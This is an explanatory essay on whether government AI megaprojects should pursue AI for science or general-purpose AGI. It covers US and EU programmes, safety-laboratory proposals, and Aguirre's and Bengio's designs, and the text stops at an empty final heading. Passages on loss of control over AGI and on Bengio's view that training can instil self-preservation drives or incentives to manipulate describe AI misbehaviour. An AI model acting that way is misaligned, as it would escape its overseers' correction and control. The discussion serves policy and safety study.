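# Should public AI megaprojects target AI for science or general-purpose AGI?

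## What kinds of public AI project have been proposed?

A public AI megaproject is a very large artificial intelligence programme that one or more governments fund and direct. Private companies built most of the powerful AI systems now in use and decided what those systems should do. Governments are starting to spend billions on AI themselves, and officials, researchers and campaigners disagree about what to build with the money.

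One option is AI for science, meaning AI built or adapted for scientific research. It ranges from programs that predict the shapes of proteins to agents that plan and run experiments. (An agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal with little supervision.) The Genesis Mission in the United States and RAISE in the European Union are programmes of this kind. The other option is to develop general-purpose models, like those behind chatbots, which handle many unrelated tasks. A capable enough model of this kind would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Definitions of AGI vary, and some disagreements over AGI projects arise because writers use different ones.

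The main alternatives to an AI-for-science project are a national drive for AGI, a shared laboratory modeled on CERN, and a safety laboratory. Other proposals would have the state own general-purpose models or distribute computing power. Still others, such as Anthony Aguirre's "Tool AI" and Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI", would limit the kinds of systems anyone builds.

### A national AGI project

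The clearest call for a national project came in November 2024, in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's annual report. Congress set up the Commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of economic relations with China. The commissioners asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, and listed this request first in their *Recommendations* for the year. They define AGI as AI that equals or beats people in every cognitive domain and surpasses "the sharpest human minds at every task", which many writers would call superintelligence.

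They asked Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, along with funding. They also asked for the secretary of defense to give a "DX rating" to items in the AI supply chain. DX is the highest priority the Pentagon can attach to an order, and suppliers have to fill DX orders before any others, so the project would get chips ahead of other buyers.

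The commissioners reasoned that whichever country leads in technologies with a first-mover advantage will tip the balance of power. Michael Kuiken, who proposed the idea to his fellow commissioners, told Axios that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed". He expected industry to do the work under contract, as he said it had for the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

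That last claim had little support. The chapter's key findings are that the United States leads in AI models and total computing power and that China's record is mixed. They mention no Chinese AGI programme. Two years later, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still judged that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the Commission's staff, locates China's growing advantage in open models and in the data its factories generate as they use AI. A crash programme to reach AGI first would not obviously counter that advantage.

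Axios also asked Kuiken whether people might lose control of AGI. Kuiken acknowledged risks along the way but said most people would rather the American government have the capability than the Chinese government. That answer compares two owners and doesn't address the worry that neither would be in control. Rendall and colleagues list this as the third danger, after losing the race and starting a war.

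In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, object to the plan on strategic grounds. They consider how China would respond if the United States gathered its best researchers and chips in a desert compound, in plain view of satellites, with the stated aim of building superintelligence. They argue that China would be in danger if the Americans lost control of what they built and at their mercy if they kept it, so China would have reason to stop the project before it was finished.

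It would also have the means to do so. Its spies could learn what to target, and insiders or hackers could then quietly spoil a training run, much as the Stuxnet malware aimed to damage Iran's uranium enrichment. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on cooling systems or power plants, or use missiles as a last resort. Defence is harder. The authors estimate that burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the site would still be vulnerable to insiders. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the great powers' position.

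The evidence that a public AI megaproject would invite sabotage is mostly analogy. Hendrycks and colleagues also observe that large companies are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects". If ambition alone invited sabotage, those companies would be targets too, and a public project would add only the risk that comes from being run by a government. That added risk may be large, but nobody has measured it.

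Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also oppose a race, but in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) they doubt that the standoff would hold. They argue that better AI surveillance could make covert sabotage infeasible. If projects also became hard to hack, the only threat left would be a ballistic strike, a situation they consider dangerously unstable. This objection doesn't help the Commission's case, because a national project would either fail through sabotage or leave a rival with only missiles to stop it.

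In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) support a public AGI project but prefer Apollo as the model. Matt Chessen is a former US diplomat at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They published the piece in Lawfare, which covers law and security. They note that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4 percent of American output a year, equal to some $100 billion today, but that the Manhattan Project was a secret military effort with a single intended use, while Apollo was public and civilian and had many uses. They expect AGI to behave like a general-purpose technology, so that the country that applies it most widely gains most. They think secrecy would hinder that wide use and feed public distrust, as they believe the association with the bomb did for nuclear power.

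Chessen and Martell's Apollo would have seven jobs. It would spread AI through society, using something like the agricultural extension offices that once taught farmers new methods. It would build civilian applications in education and health care, pay for technical approaches that companies neglect, and fund safety and security research. It would also assemble national data, expand energy supply, and conduct diplomacy with China to prevent an arms race. Much of this would be worth doing even if AGI never arrived, so the plan is closer to a science programme than its title suggests. Chessen and Martell want the knowledge to spread, but they also call the most expensive models critical national assets that need protection from theft, and they don't settle which goal should take priority.

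The case for a state-run project is stronger than these critics allow. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, makes part of it in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Belfield observes that companies answer to shareholders and competitors, have limited money, and do not bear the harms they impose on everyone else, all of which pushes them to release early. Their security was also poor. RAND researchers grade the protection of AI models on five levels, and in 2024 no company reached the third, at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs or a disloyal employee. Stopping a determined state takes the fourth or fifth level, which requires intrusive vetting, travel restrictions and windowless rooms without personal devices. Belfield doubts that any company would accept such rules unless a government imposed them on its competitors too.

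The same rules would slow research and drive staff away. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a large fraction of the top researchers in an American project would have to be Chinese nationals, whom a strict clearance system tends to exclude.

Belfield prefers a public-private partnership led by the United States and joined by its democratic allies. He compares it with a private project and a purely national one on seven properties, and ranks it first on five. He expects it to be the most legitimate and the safest, the least likely to set off a race or a war, and the hardest to misuse, but also the hardest to bring about. The national project ranks first only on security. It ranks last on racing, war and misuse, because other states would fear it and it would concentrate power at home. The private project is the easiest to bring about, since several already exist, but it ranks last on legitimacy,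 security and safety.

These are one scholar's judgements, and he does not claim that they settle the debate. He bases his proposal on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies pay in and receive tiered access. He puts the programme's initial cost at $400 billion and acknowledges its notorious overruns. The partners would start with a pilot, in which they would order the next generation of chips in advance, train one frontier model (a model among the most capable at the time) under strict testing, and share access to it. They would scale up and absorb the remaining private and national efforts only if the pilot went well.

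Belfield argues that a project involving allies and companies would alarm a rival less, because a leader cannot easily plan a surprise attack in secret when all of them have to agree. The partners would also have to tell one another when a training run starts and how much computing power it uses, and they could share some of this information with an adversary to reassure it. But he expects Washington to make the final decisions and only consult its partners, so Beijing may still see the project as American.

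### A "CERN for AI"

CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. According to Chatham House, it grew out of an effort to rebuild European science after the Second World War and opened in 1954. Countries pooled their money because particle accelerators had become too expensive for universities and then for small countries. Training large AI models has become expensive in a similar way, and people have used the comparison to argue for quite different kinds of AI project. In a debate on the idea, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy asked whether such a body should train frontier models, build socially useful applications or do basic safety research, and whether it would be a building, a network or a fund.

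CLAIRE, a network of European AI laboratories that researchers founded in 2018, used the phrase for a large public institute covering all of AI research. According to CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), two of its founders, Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, still want a single centre that combines talent, infrastructure and long-term public funding, and they consider distributed investments in computing insufficient. The aim is to advance the science of AI and European independence in it, which differs from AI for science. Belfield cites a 2024 news report that the European Commission was weighing proposals to spend €100 billion on CERN-inspired AI research over five to seven years.

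In 2023, LAION, a German non-profit that releases open datasets and models, proposed a different kind of CERN for AI, which would be mostly a supercomputer. Its petition asked for an international, publicly funded machine with at least 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that train AI. Researchers would use it to build large general-purpose models in the open and to study their safety.

European think tanks then proposed the idea as industrial policy. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* concludes that competing in the market for large general-purpose models costs too much for any single European government or company. The think tank wants Europe to train its own models and to make them trustworthy, a problem it considers unsolved. Its *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimates that matching the leading companies by 2026 would take about 200,000 of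 Nvidia's GB200 superchips at no more than five sites. Each superchip has two graphics processors, so this is about four times LAION's minimum, in newer hardware. The centre's *Building CERN for AI* models the organisation more on ARPA than on CERN. ARPA is a type of American agency that gives programme managers wide freedom to back risky research.

In July 2024 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why EU’s AI development needs a CERN moment* welcomed the pledge. The Commission's later initiatives disappointed many of the people who had asked for a CERN-like project. *The European Commission is playing with words*, a commentary in Science Business, argues that these initiatives fall far short of CERN, which rests on a binding treaty between governments.

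Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, blames the slow progress on the lack of a detailed plan that fits the incentives of companies and states (*My recent lecture at Berkeley*). Some industry leaders are sympathetic, but there is still no such plan. At Davos in January 2026, the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, said he would support a pause if every other company joined, and that he had always hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI drew near (remarks reproduced in the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026).

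The CERN analogy also fails because frontier AI has many military uses. Particle physics has few, so adversaries can share the laboratory. Belfield concludes that a joint American and Chinese AI project is neither feasible nor desirable. Hendrycks and colleagues go further and class a CERN for AI as a less-cited variant of the same monopoly strategy as the Manhattan Project. That seems fair for a version that seeks sole control of the most advanced AI, but it hardly applies to an institute for basic research or to a European effort to catch up with the leaders, not exclude them.

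### Laboratories for safety

Some people who talk about a CERN for AI mean a "CERN for AI safety". PYMNTS summarises an outline by researchers at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, for a joint international laboratory to address the risks of highly advanced AI. Two plans from 2023 are more detailed, and differ most in what they would still allow everyone else to do.

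*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest version. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would outlaw any outside training run above a set amount of computation, and the paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ floating point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ by Belfield's figures, or twenty times the limit, so the ban would have stopped anyone outside MAGIC from training another model that size. Cloud companies would enforce the limit, since they already track large computing jobs. Members would also keep a register of advanced chips and deny them to countries that refused to sign.

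MAGIC would bring together leading AI researchers from around the world, under working conditions closer to those of a weapons laboratory than a university. They would face background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and they would know only their own part of the work. They could be imprisoned for leaks, and a non-compete clause would keep them out of similar projects after they left. The suggested location is a neutral site such as Singapore. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that pairs MAGIC with a global cap on computation, argues that the cap would make careful work possible because the staff would have nobody to race.

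MAGIC is an AGI project that would begin with AI for science, and its mandate is wider than that of the safety laboratories it is often grouped with. Staff would redesign models of roughly GPT-4's ability until they could prove the models safe, and only then make them more capable. If the proof failed, they would stop and wait. The first products would be narrow scientific systems, such as successors to AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein structure predictor. They might also include medical breakthroughs. General-purpose systems would follow if the early ones proved safe enough.

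Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their proposal. Safer designs may perform worse, a loss they call a "safety tax", and one central laboratory may find fewer ideas than many competing ones. Results could also leak, and a method for getting the same ability from a smaller opaque model would make the largest models even stronger. They do not address political feasibility. Their promise that narrow AI would continue undisturbed also needs qualifying, because a cap on computation applies regardless of a model's purpose and would therefore restrict a large enough scientific model too.

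Sentinel, the milder plan, would be a national laboratory that later grew into an international one. Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *A New National Purpose*, a report for the former British politicians Tony Blair and William Hague. Sentinel would develop ways to examine and contain advanced AI systems, keep Britain and its partners informed about frontier AI, and look for more interpretable designs that companies have little commercial reason to pursue. The report recommended a technical leader, perhaps the head of a frontier company's laboratory, and a staff that included lawyers, economists and philosophers as well as scientists. It cited DeepMind's spending of about £1 billion a year as a reference point for the budget, and advised against funding Sentinel at all if the money would not make it globally relevant.

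Under Sentinel, companies would at first volunteer their code and model details for inspection, and nothing would be banned. Governments might later make inspection compulsory. The report also mentions international bans on particular capabilities, such as AI that copies itself without human help, but leaves those to treaties.

One objection to a safety laboratory is that the dangers that most need study appear in the most capable models. If the laboratory trains such models itself, it joins the race to build them, but without them it can study only older systems. Hausenloy and colleagues also quote the chief executive of Anthropic saying that a developer must release a model to a million people before discovering some of what it can do, and a sealed facility could not learn this way. MAGIC would avoid the race by ending competition. Sentinel would work on the best existing models and leave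 others to build better ones, at least until safety improved.

Britain has since tried something close to the second approach. Its AI Security Institute tests powerful models before their release, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that it was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026. So a public laboratory can study the most advanced models without building them. But the institute needed Anthropic's permission for that access, and testing other developers' models covers only part of Sentinel's purpose. It provides little evidence about whether a public laboratory could invent a safer kind of AI.

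Another objection is that research is the wrong thing to fund. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the realistic versions of a CERN would do little for safety, while the versions that would do a lot, such as a pause combined with a merger of all the companies, are probably unachievable. On this view, the shortage is of enforcement and political will. The post proposes a treaty that sets red lines, followed by an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and cites the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals as a precedent for that order. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the same protocol in support of MAGIC. Both sides want a ban enforced by inspectors, but they disagree about whether governments would keep to one for long without a laboratory where the banned work could legally be done.

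## What are governments building for AI in science?

The United States and the European Union have both started programmes that apply AI to science, while a Manhattan Project for AGI and a sealed international laboratory remain proposals. The American programme is much larger, but the Department of Energy was struggling to get Congress to fund it before it had its present name.

### FASST

In May 2024 the US Department of Energy announced Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). The department oversees 17 national laboratories, which have powerful supercomputers and decades of experimental data. Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk asked people to imagine a model that works like ChatGPT but "speaks physics and chemistry", according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024).

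Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced a bill in July 2024 to set up the programme. It would have authorised $12 billion over five years, according to Defense One's *Senators seek to advance AI capabilities at national labs* (2024). The original text of the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) covered training data, computing, new models, and adapting those models to problems in science, energy and national security. It would also have given at least eight research centres at the national laboratories $30 million or more each per year.

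The senators wanted the department to work on "frontier AI" as well as narrow scientific tools. They defined frontier AI to include models more capable than any that existed, many of them able to do a wide variety of tasks. They also asked for research on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend, and for a programme to evaluate and reduce the risks of AI.

*DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research* (Dabbs, 2024) pointed out that the department could not start FASST without an appropriation. A Senate committee sent an amended bill to the full chamber on 21 November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election, but Congress never passed it. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who keeps public notes on the department's programmes, recorded in November that FASST had no funding and officials were still collecting public comments on it.

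### The Genesis Mission

Trump revived the idea as the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the executive order that created the programme, compares it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. But the order is about using AI for scientific discovery and never mentions AGI.

Trump instructed the energy secretary to build a single platform that connects supercomputers and cloud computing with federal scientific data and automated laboratories. Researchers would use it to train scientific foundation models, which are large models that are trained on scientific data and can be adapted to many tasks within a field. They would also create agents to test hypotheses and automate research. In materials science, for example, a model might propose a compound with a useful property. A robotic laboratory would then make and measure the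 compound, and the model would use the results to improve its next proposal.

The order set a quick schedule. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 national challenges, 90 days to identify the computers it could use, 120 days to choose the first datasets and models, and 240 days to review robotic laboratories. Within 270 days, if Congress had provided the money, it had to try to show the platform working on at least one challenge. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that the department unveiled a platform within the year. Trump also required cybersecurity and user vetting, but the order has no counterpart to the AI risk programme in the FASST bill.

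The department added its own target, which is to make American scientists and engineers twice as productive, and double the impact of their work, within ten years. The mission's director, Under Secretary for Science Darío Gil, wants the national laboratories to do it in half that time, according to Physics Today's *FYI science policy briefs* (2026). It is not obvious how to tell whether either goal has been met. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Gil told a House committee he would look at computing capacity, the size and quality of datasets, the models' ability to solve problems, and whether scientists adopt them. All four could improve without any increase in discoveries, although the order also calls for an annual report that includes measurable scientific advances.

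In February 2026 the department published 26 challenges for the mission. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, classes only eight of them as basic science. Seven aim to cut costs, six concern national security and three manufacturing. The last two cover data centres and the digitisation of old nuclear records. Some of the challenges have numerical targets, such as building nuclear reactors at least twice as fast and cutting their operating costs by more than half.

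The think tank considers 26 challenges too many, and it describes the mission as an effort to put AI into everything the department does, including permits and paperwork. So "AI for science" is a loose description. The challenges still have little in common with an AGI project, because most require models built for one job. The think tank expects ready-made language models will not be enough for them.

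In July 2026 the White House extended the Genesis Mission beyond the Energy Department. More than 15 agencies joined, bringing their own data and problems to work on, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Health agencies will look for the causes of chronic disease and childhood cancers, and NASA will search more than 150 petabytes of data from telescopes and spacecraft. The defence and nuclear agencies will use AI agents to speed up the design of weapons components.

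The same day, the Energy Department announced its first 278 research projects, chosen from more than 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The department had planned small awards, which pay $500,000 to $750,000 for a first demonstration, and large ones, which were to pay $6 million to $15 million over three years.

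In October the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission added 12 large awards worth $159 million and six small ones, and its first-year total is now 297 projects. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists among the large projects a simulation of an experimental fusion device, a fivefold expansion of a database of RNA structures, and tools for designing microchips that survive radiation and extreme cold.

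### Where the money comes from

Trump's order committed no money. The department announced $320 million for AI projects in December 2025, mostly at its own laboratories, but Zhang notes that it had opened some of the competitions for these awards in 2024, before the mission existed. Lockwood accuses the department of relabelling its existing budget as Genesis funding, citing $79 million for SciDAC, a long-running scientific computing programme, and $16 million for a fusion experiment called DIII-D.

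Lockwood makes a similar charge about the $293 million that the department offered in March 2026 for work on the challenges. He believes officials took the money from the research budgets of other offices, which then had to compete to win it back. He cites no document for this, but the Institute for Progress also finds that most of the mission's funding came from the department's regular appropriations. Some of the funding was new, because a July 2025 budget law added $150 million for civilian AI research at the department and $115 million for the agency that maintains nuclear weapons. Even if all $265 million had gone into the two rounds of funding, it would have covered less than half of their $613 million.

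Sources also disagree about what the $5 billion that the White House announced in July covers. Skinner (2026), writing for a group that follows state and federal science policy, describes it as a sum that the Energy Department's 278 projects would share. The White House release and E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* describe it as the combined commitments of federal agencies. The second reading must be right, or close to it. According to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), the department had offered only $293 million for the projects, and the largest award, $60 million for nuclear energy, is about a fifth of that.

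The agencies' announcements add up to about $2.4 billion, short of the full $5 billion. The Defense Department expects to commit over $200 million for fiscal year 2026 and over $1.3 billion for 2027, though Congress had not yet passed the 2027 budget. The National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $583 million, NASA's administrator estimated over $100 million across several years, and the Energy Department put in over $250 million. Companies and other partners have pledged another $2.5 billion, largely as computing power and access to their models.

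Many scientists worry more about what the department will stop funding than about the labels. When the department created an office for AI and quantum computing in late 2025, the journalist Adrian Cho reported fears that its Office of Science, the country's largest funder of the physical sciences, would shrink. The White House's 2027 budget request would end most research on atmospheric and environmental systems, and the remaining modelling work would focus on AI and Genesis, according to AIP.

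The White House requested $1.2 billion for the new AI and quantum office. But the request for all the programmes under Gil rose by only $116 million, to $8.38 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. If that total includes the new office, as seems likely, most of the office's budget would come from other research or from existing work that moves into it.

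Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). He told Wilkinson that too little funding limits the mission's impact and that it cannot succeed at the scale he wants unless Congress adopts it as its own. He also wants a bipartisan law to make the mission permanent, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026).

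Both chambers of Congress rejected the request for $1.2 billion. In November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work in three of the department's offices. That is roughly a fifth of what the FASST bill would have authorised each year, and less than half a percent of the $100 billion a year that Chessen and Martell give as the modern equivalent of the Manhattan Project. In early December the two chambers had yet to agree on a final figure, and the department was running on a stopgap budget due to expire on 11 December.

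### "Super Intelligence for science"

The Energy Department's October announcement describes the new projects as work on "Super Intelligence for science". This wording does not by itself show a shift towards AGI, because on 29 September Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the new term covers exactly what American law already defines as AI. The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress, so the meaning could still change.

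The department's press office seems to have replaced "AI" with "SI" line by line. One project, on underground heat reservoirs, is still called a "Multi-agent AI Expert" in its title but an "SI platform" in its description. None of the projects in the October list resembles the AGI that the U.S.-China Commission wanted.

A change in what the department builds would be better evidence of a turn towards general-purpose AI. One project worth watching is a consortium led by Argonne National Laboratory, which received $30 million in the December 2025 awards and aims to build self-improving models that work across several fields of science and engineering. That is broader than a model of one fusion device, but $30 million is very little by the standards of companies that train frontier models.

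### RAISE

The European Commission launched the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) on 3 November 2025, three weeks before Trump signed the Genesis order. It began as a pilot with €107 million in grants from Horizon Europe, the EU's €93.5 billion research programme. The planned grants included €30 million for foundation models in areas such as materials and climate, €32 million for laboratory automation and €30 million for a doctoral network. The Commission set aside a separate €600 million from Horizon Europe for large AI computing centres.

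The Commission also intends RAISE to fulfil Ursula von der Leyen's promise of a "CERN for AI", according to Science|Business (2025). Unlike most earlier proposals by that name, RAISE links existing laboratories instead of creating an institute. Maria Cristina Russo, a director in the Commission's research department, described it as a platform that would give a biologist in Copenhagen or a humanities scholar in Rome access to large-scale AI.

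This makes some sense, because European companies had fallen behind in large language models and catching up would have cost far more than €107 million. Officials hoped that Europe could lead in applying AI to research, where it already has strong laboratories and no one was yet dominant. The promise therefore changed from building better AI to helping scientists use it.

The reception was mixed. Kurt Deketelaere, who heads a league of research universities, called the plan visionary but asked for sustained funding. The investor Nathan Benaich attended three sessions on RAISE and still had no idea what it was in concrete terms. He thinks EU investments in AI are consistently 10 to 100 times too small. Thomas Jørgensen of the European University Association called RAISE "a process rather than a structure". He supports closer coordination but points out that some fields lack data while others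 lack computing power or people, so a single European programme may not suit them all.

Speed may be a more serious problem than size. Most of the grants fall under the Horizon work programme for 2026 and 2027, so some projects may not start until 2028 or 2029. Once they start, they are hard to change. Anna Kreshuk, a machine learning researcher at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, said in 2025 that current Horizon projects had been planned before ChatGPT came out and had little room to adapt. The EU's research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, accepts this criticism and wants to let scientists change course mid-project.

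The Commission hopes to expand RAISE in its next research programme, which begins in 2028 and should include a "moonshot" on next-generation AI. Liviu Stirbat, who heads the Commission's unit for AI in science, expects the moonshot to go beyond large language models to AI based on physics or other sciences. He wants to lead whatever comes next rather than "chase the train now". The moonshot is the part of the plan closest to CLAIRE's aim of advancing AI itself. It is also the hardest part to classify as AI for science, because a new kind of AI that outperformed language models would probably have uses well beyond science.

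### China as the rival

American officials usually justify Genesis by pointing to China. Gil told Congress in December 2025 that an adversary that adopted AI for science faster would end up 1,000 times better, not 10 percent better. Liu (2026) reports in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that in April 2026 Gil named China as the competitor setting the pace and warned of "strategic surprise". The factor of 1,000 comes from some calculations that AI models can run that much faster than older methods. A laboratory with this speedup would not make 1,000 times as many discoveries, because it would still have to fund and run experiments.

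European officials have used China in nearly the opposite way. At the launch of RAISE, Russo said that the United States and China were strong on AI but had no strategy or dedicated actions for AI in science. She was wrong about China, whose science ministry and main foundation for basic research had started a programme on AI-driven science in March 2023. In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a national "AI+" plan that puts science first among its fields of application. The plan calls for scientific foundation models, research facilities upgraded with AI, and shared scientific datasets, which is close to what Trump ordered three months later.

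A plan like this shows Beijing's goals but not its progress. The evidence of progress is firmer in computing. The Institute for Progress reports that China recently took the lead in conventional supercomputing, which scientists use for simulations. This lead supports Gil's argument that American laboratories need better machines.

The country with the best machines won't necessarily win. Like Chessen and Martell, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding expects the country that spreads AI most widely to gain the most, and he adds that spreading it takes skilled people and close ties between universities and companies. If Ding is right, the White House's other budget proposals could hurt the United States more than Genesis helps it. For 2027, the White House asked Congress to cut the budget of the NSF, which funds much of the basic research at American universities, from about $8.8 billion to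 $4.0 billion.

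## Is a science project safer than an AGI project?

Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of AI. He thinks people can get most of what they want from AI without building the most dangerous kind, and he wants governments to fund science as part of that plan. Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited AI researchers, has proposed an AI system that would help scientists but have no goals of its own.

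### Tool AI

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) breaks AGI down into three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). It reserves "full" AGI for systems that match or exceed the most capable humans in all three, which is a stricter definition than many people use.

Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining all three properties. A system with all three could replace people wholesale, and he doubts anyone could control one much smarter than its makers. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous but can do only one thing, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go player, is superhuman but just as narrow. Systems with two of the properties are more useful than these but also riskier. He calls AI without all three "Tool AI", as long as people can control it. He doesn't claim such tools are safe, and compares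 them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

*Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, argues that we "may lose surprisingly little" by stopping at AI tools rather than building AGI. The world already has nuclear physicists and medical researchers, and Aguirre would rather give them better instruments than build replacements. He proposes an Apollo-style programme for controllable AI. Its researchers would develop secure software, chips that let regulators track and limit computing, and mathematical proofs that a system has a given feature, such as a working off-switch. The Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health would jointly run a national investment in AI for science. All three now take part in the Genesis Mission.

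Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would come later without AGI, and calls this "a real cost". But he thinks waiting is far less risky than rushing. If people later find a safe way to build AGI, almost everyone will still benefit, whereas a catastrophe could be permanent. The exceptions are people who die in the meantime of diseases that AGI would have cured. Their number depends on how much AGI would speed up medicine, which nobody knows.

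General-purpose models can already do some scientific work themselves. The Institute for Progress reports that research agents such as Kosmos and Asta, which run on large language models, can summarise scientific literature, analyse data and generate hypotheses. Performance varies between fields. In a talk on OpenAI's forum, Gabriel Manso of MIT described testing GPT-5.5 on new questions from 260 papers in seven fields. The model did better in quantum physics than in general relativity.

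These results weaken the idea that scientists need only narrow tools. They don't refute Aguirre, who would allow powerful general systems that only answer questions. His plan would give up systems that decide for themselves what to investigate and then do the research.

### Scientist AI

Bengio has proposed a question-answering system of this kind. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces the danger to two steps in how companies train AI, either of which could give a model goals that nobody chose. Models first learn to imitate human writing, including writing that expresses drives such as self-preservation. Companies then reward them for answers people like.

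A Scientist AI would have two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model would propose causal theories to explain a set of observations. It would weight each theory by how well it predicts the observations and by its length, with the weight falling exponentially as the theory gets longer. The inference machine would take a question and a possible answer and return the probability that the answer is right.

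To get that probability, the system would ideally take a weighted average of the theories' predictions. Suppose two theories fit the evidence equally well, and one gives a drug a 20 percent chance of damaging the liver while the other gives it none. The system should report 10 percent. A conventionally trained model could adopt either theory and report 20 percent or zero with too much confidence. No computer can evaluate every possible theory, so a neural network would learn to approximate the average, partly from examples that the world model generates.

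Bengio and colleagues argue that researchers could use these probabilities to design good experiments, so scientific discovery would not require an agent. More computing power should also make the system safer, because it would bring the network's answers closer to the correct probabilities. By 2025, however, researchers had tried the methods only on small, specialised problems.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) developed the idea into a formal safety case. The system would record most text as a claim that somebody made, and separately estimate whether the claim is true. Developers would never reward it for the effects of its answers on the world, so it would have no incentive to manipulate anyone. A guardrail would estimate how much each answer would raise the chance of a specified harm, and withhold the answer if the increase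 was too large.

Under the central theorem, the chance of training a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. If untrained predictors are grouped by similar error scores, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most that training could multiply that share. The argument is that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated wrong answers, and that C is small because nothing in the training rewards harm.

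They illustrate this with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, which would have to misjudge 100 messages for each of 100 users before it caused the harm in question. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of dangerous predictors would be 10 to the power of minus 20,000. They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The figure is probably far too optimistic, because all of a network's answers come from the same weights, so one false belief could cause thousands of matching errors.

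The proof is a few lines of algebra. The safety case depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small, and nobody can calculate either directly. Testers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them would not prove that R is small. The safety case also does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the predictor.

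According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched a non-profit called LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop the system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers. That is about a quarter of what the Energy Department gave to 12 Genesis projects in October 2026. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes the immediate goal as a guardrail for existing commercial models and says a new model might come later. LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA donated computing power to train and evaluate the main components at scale. A public science project could fund this work but could not yet rely on the system.

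### From tool to agent

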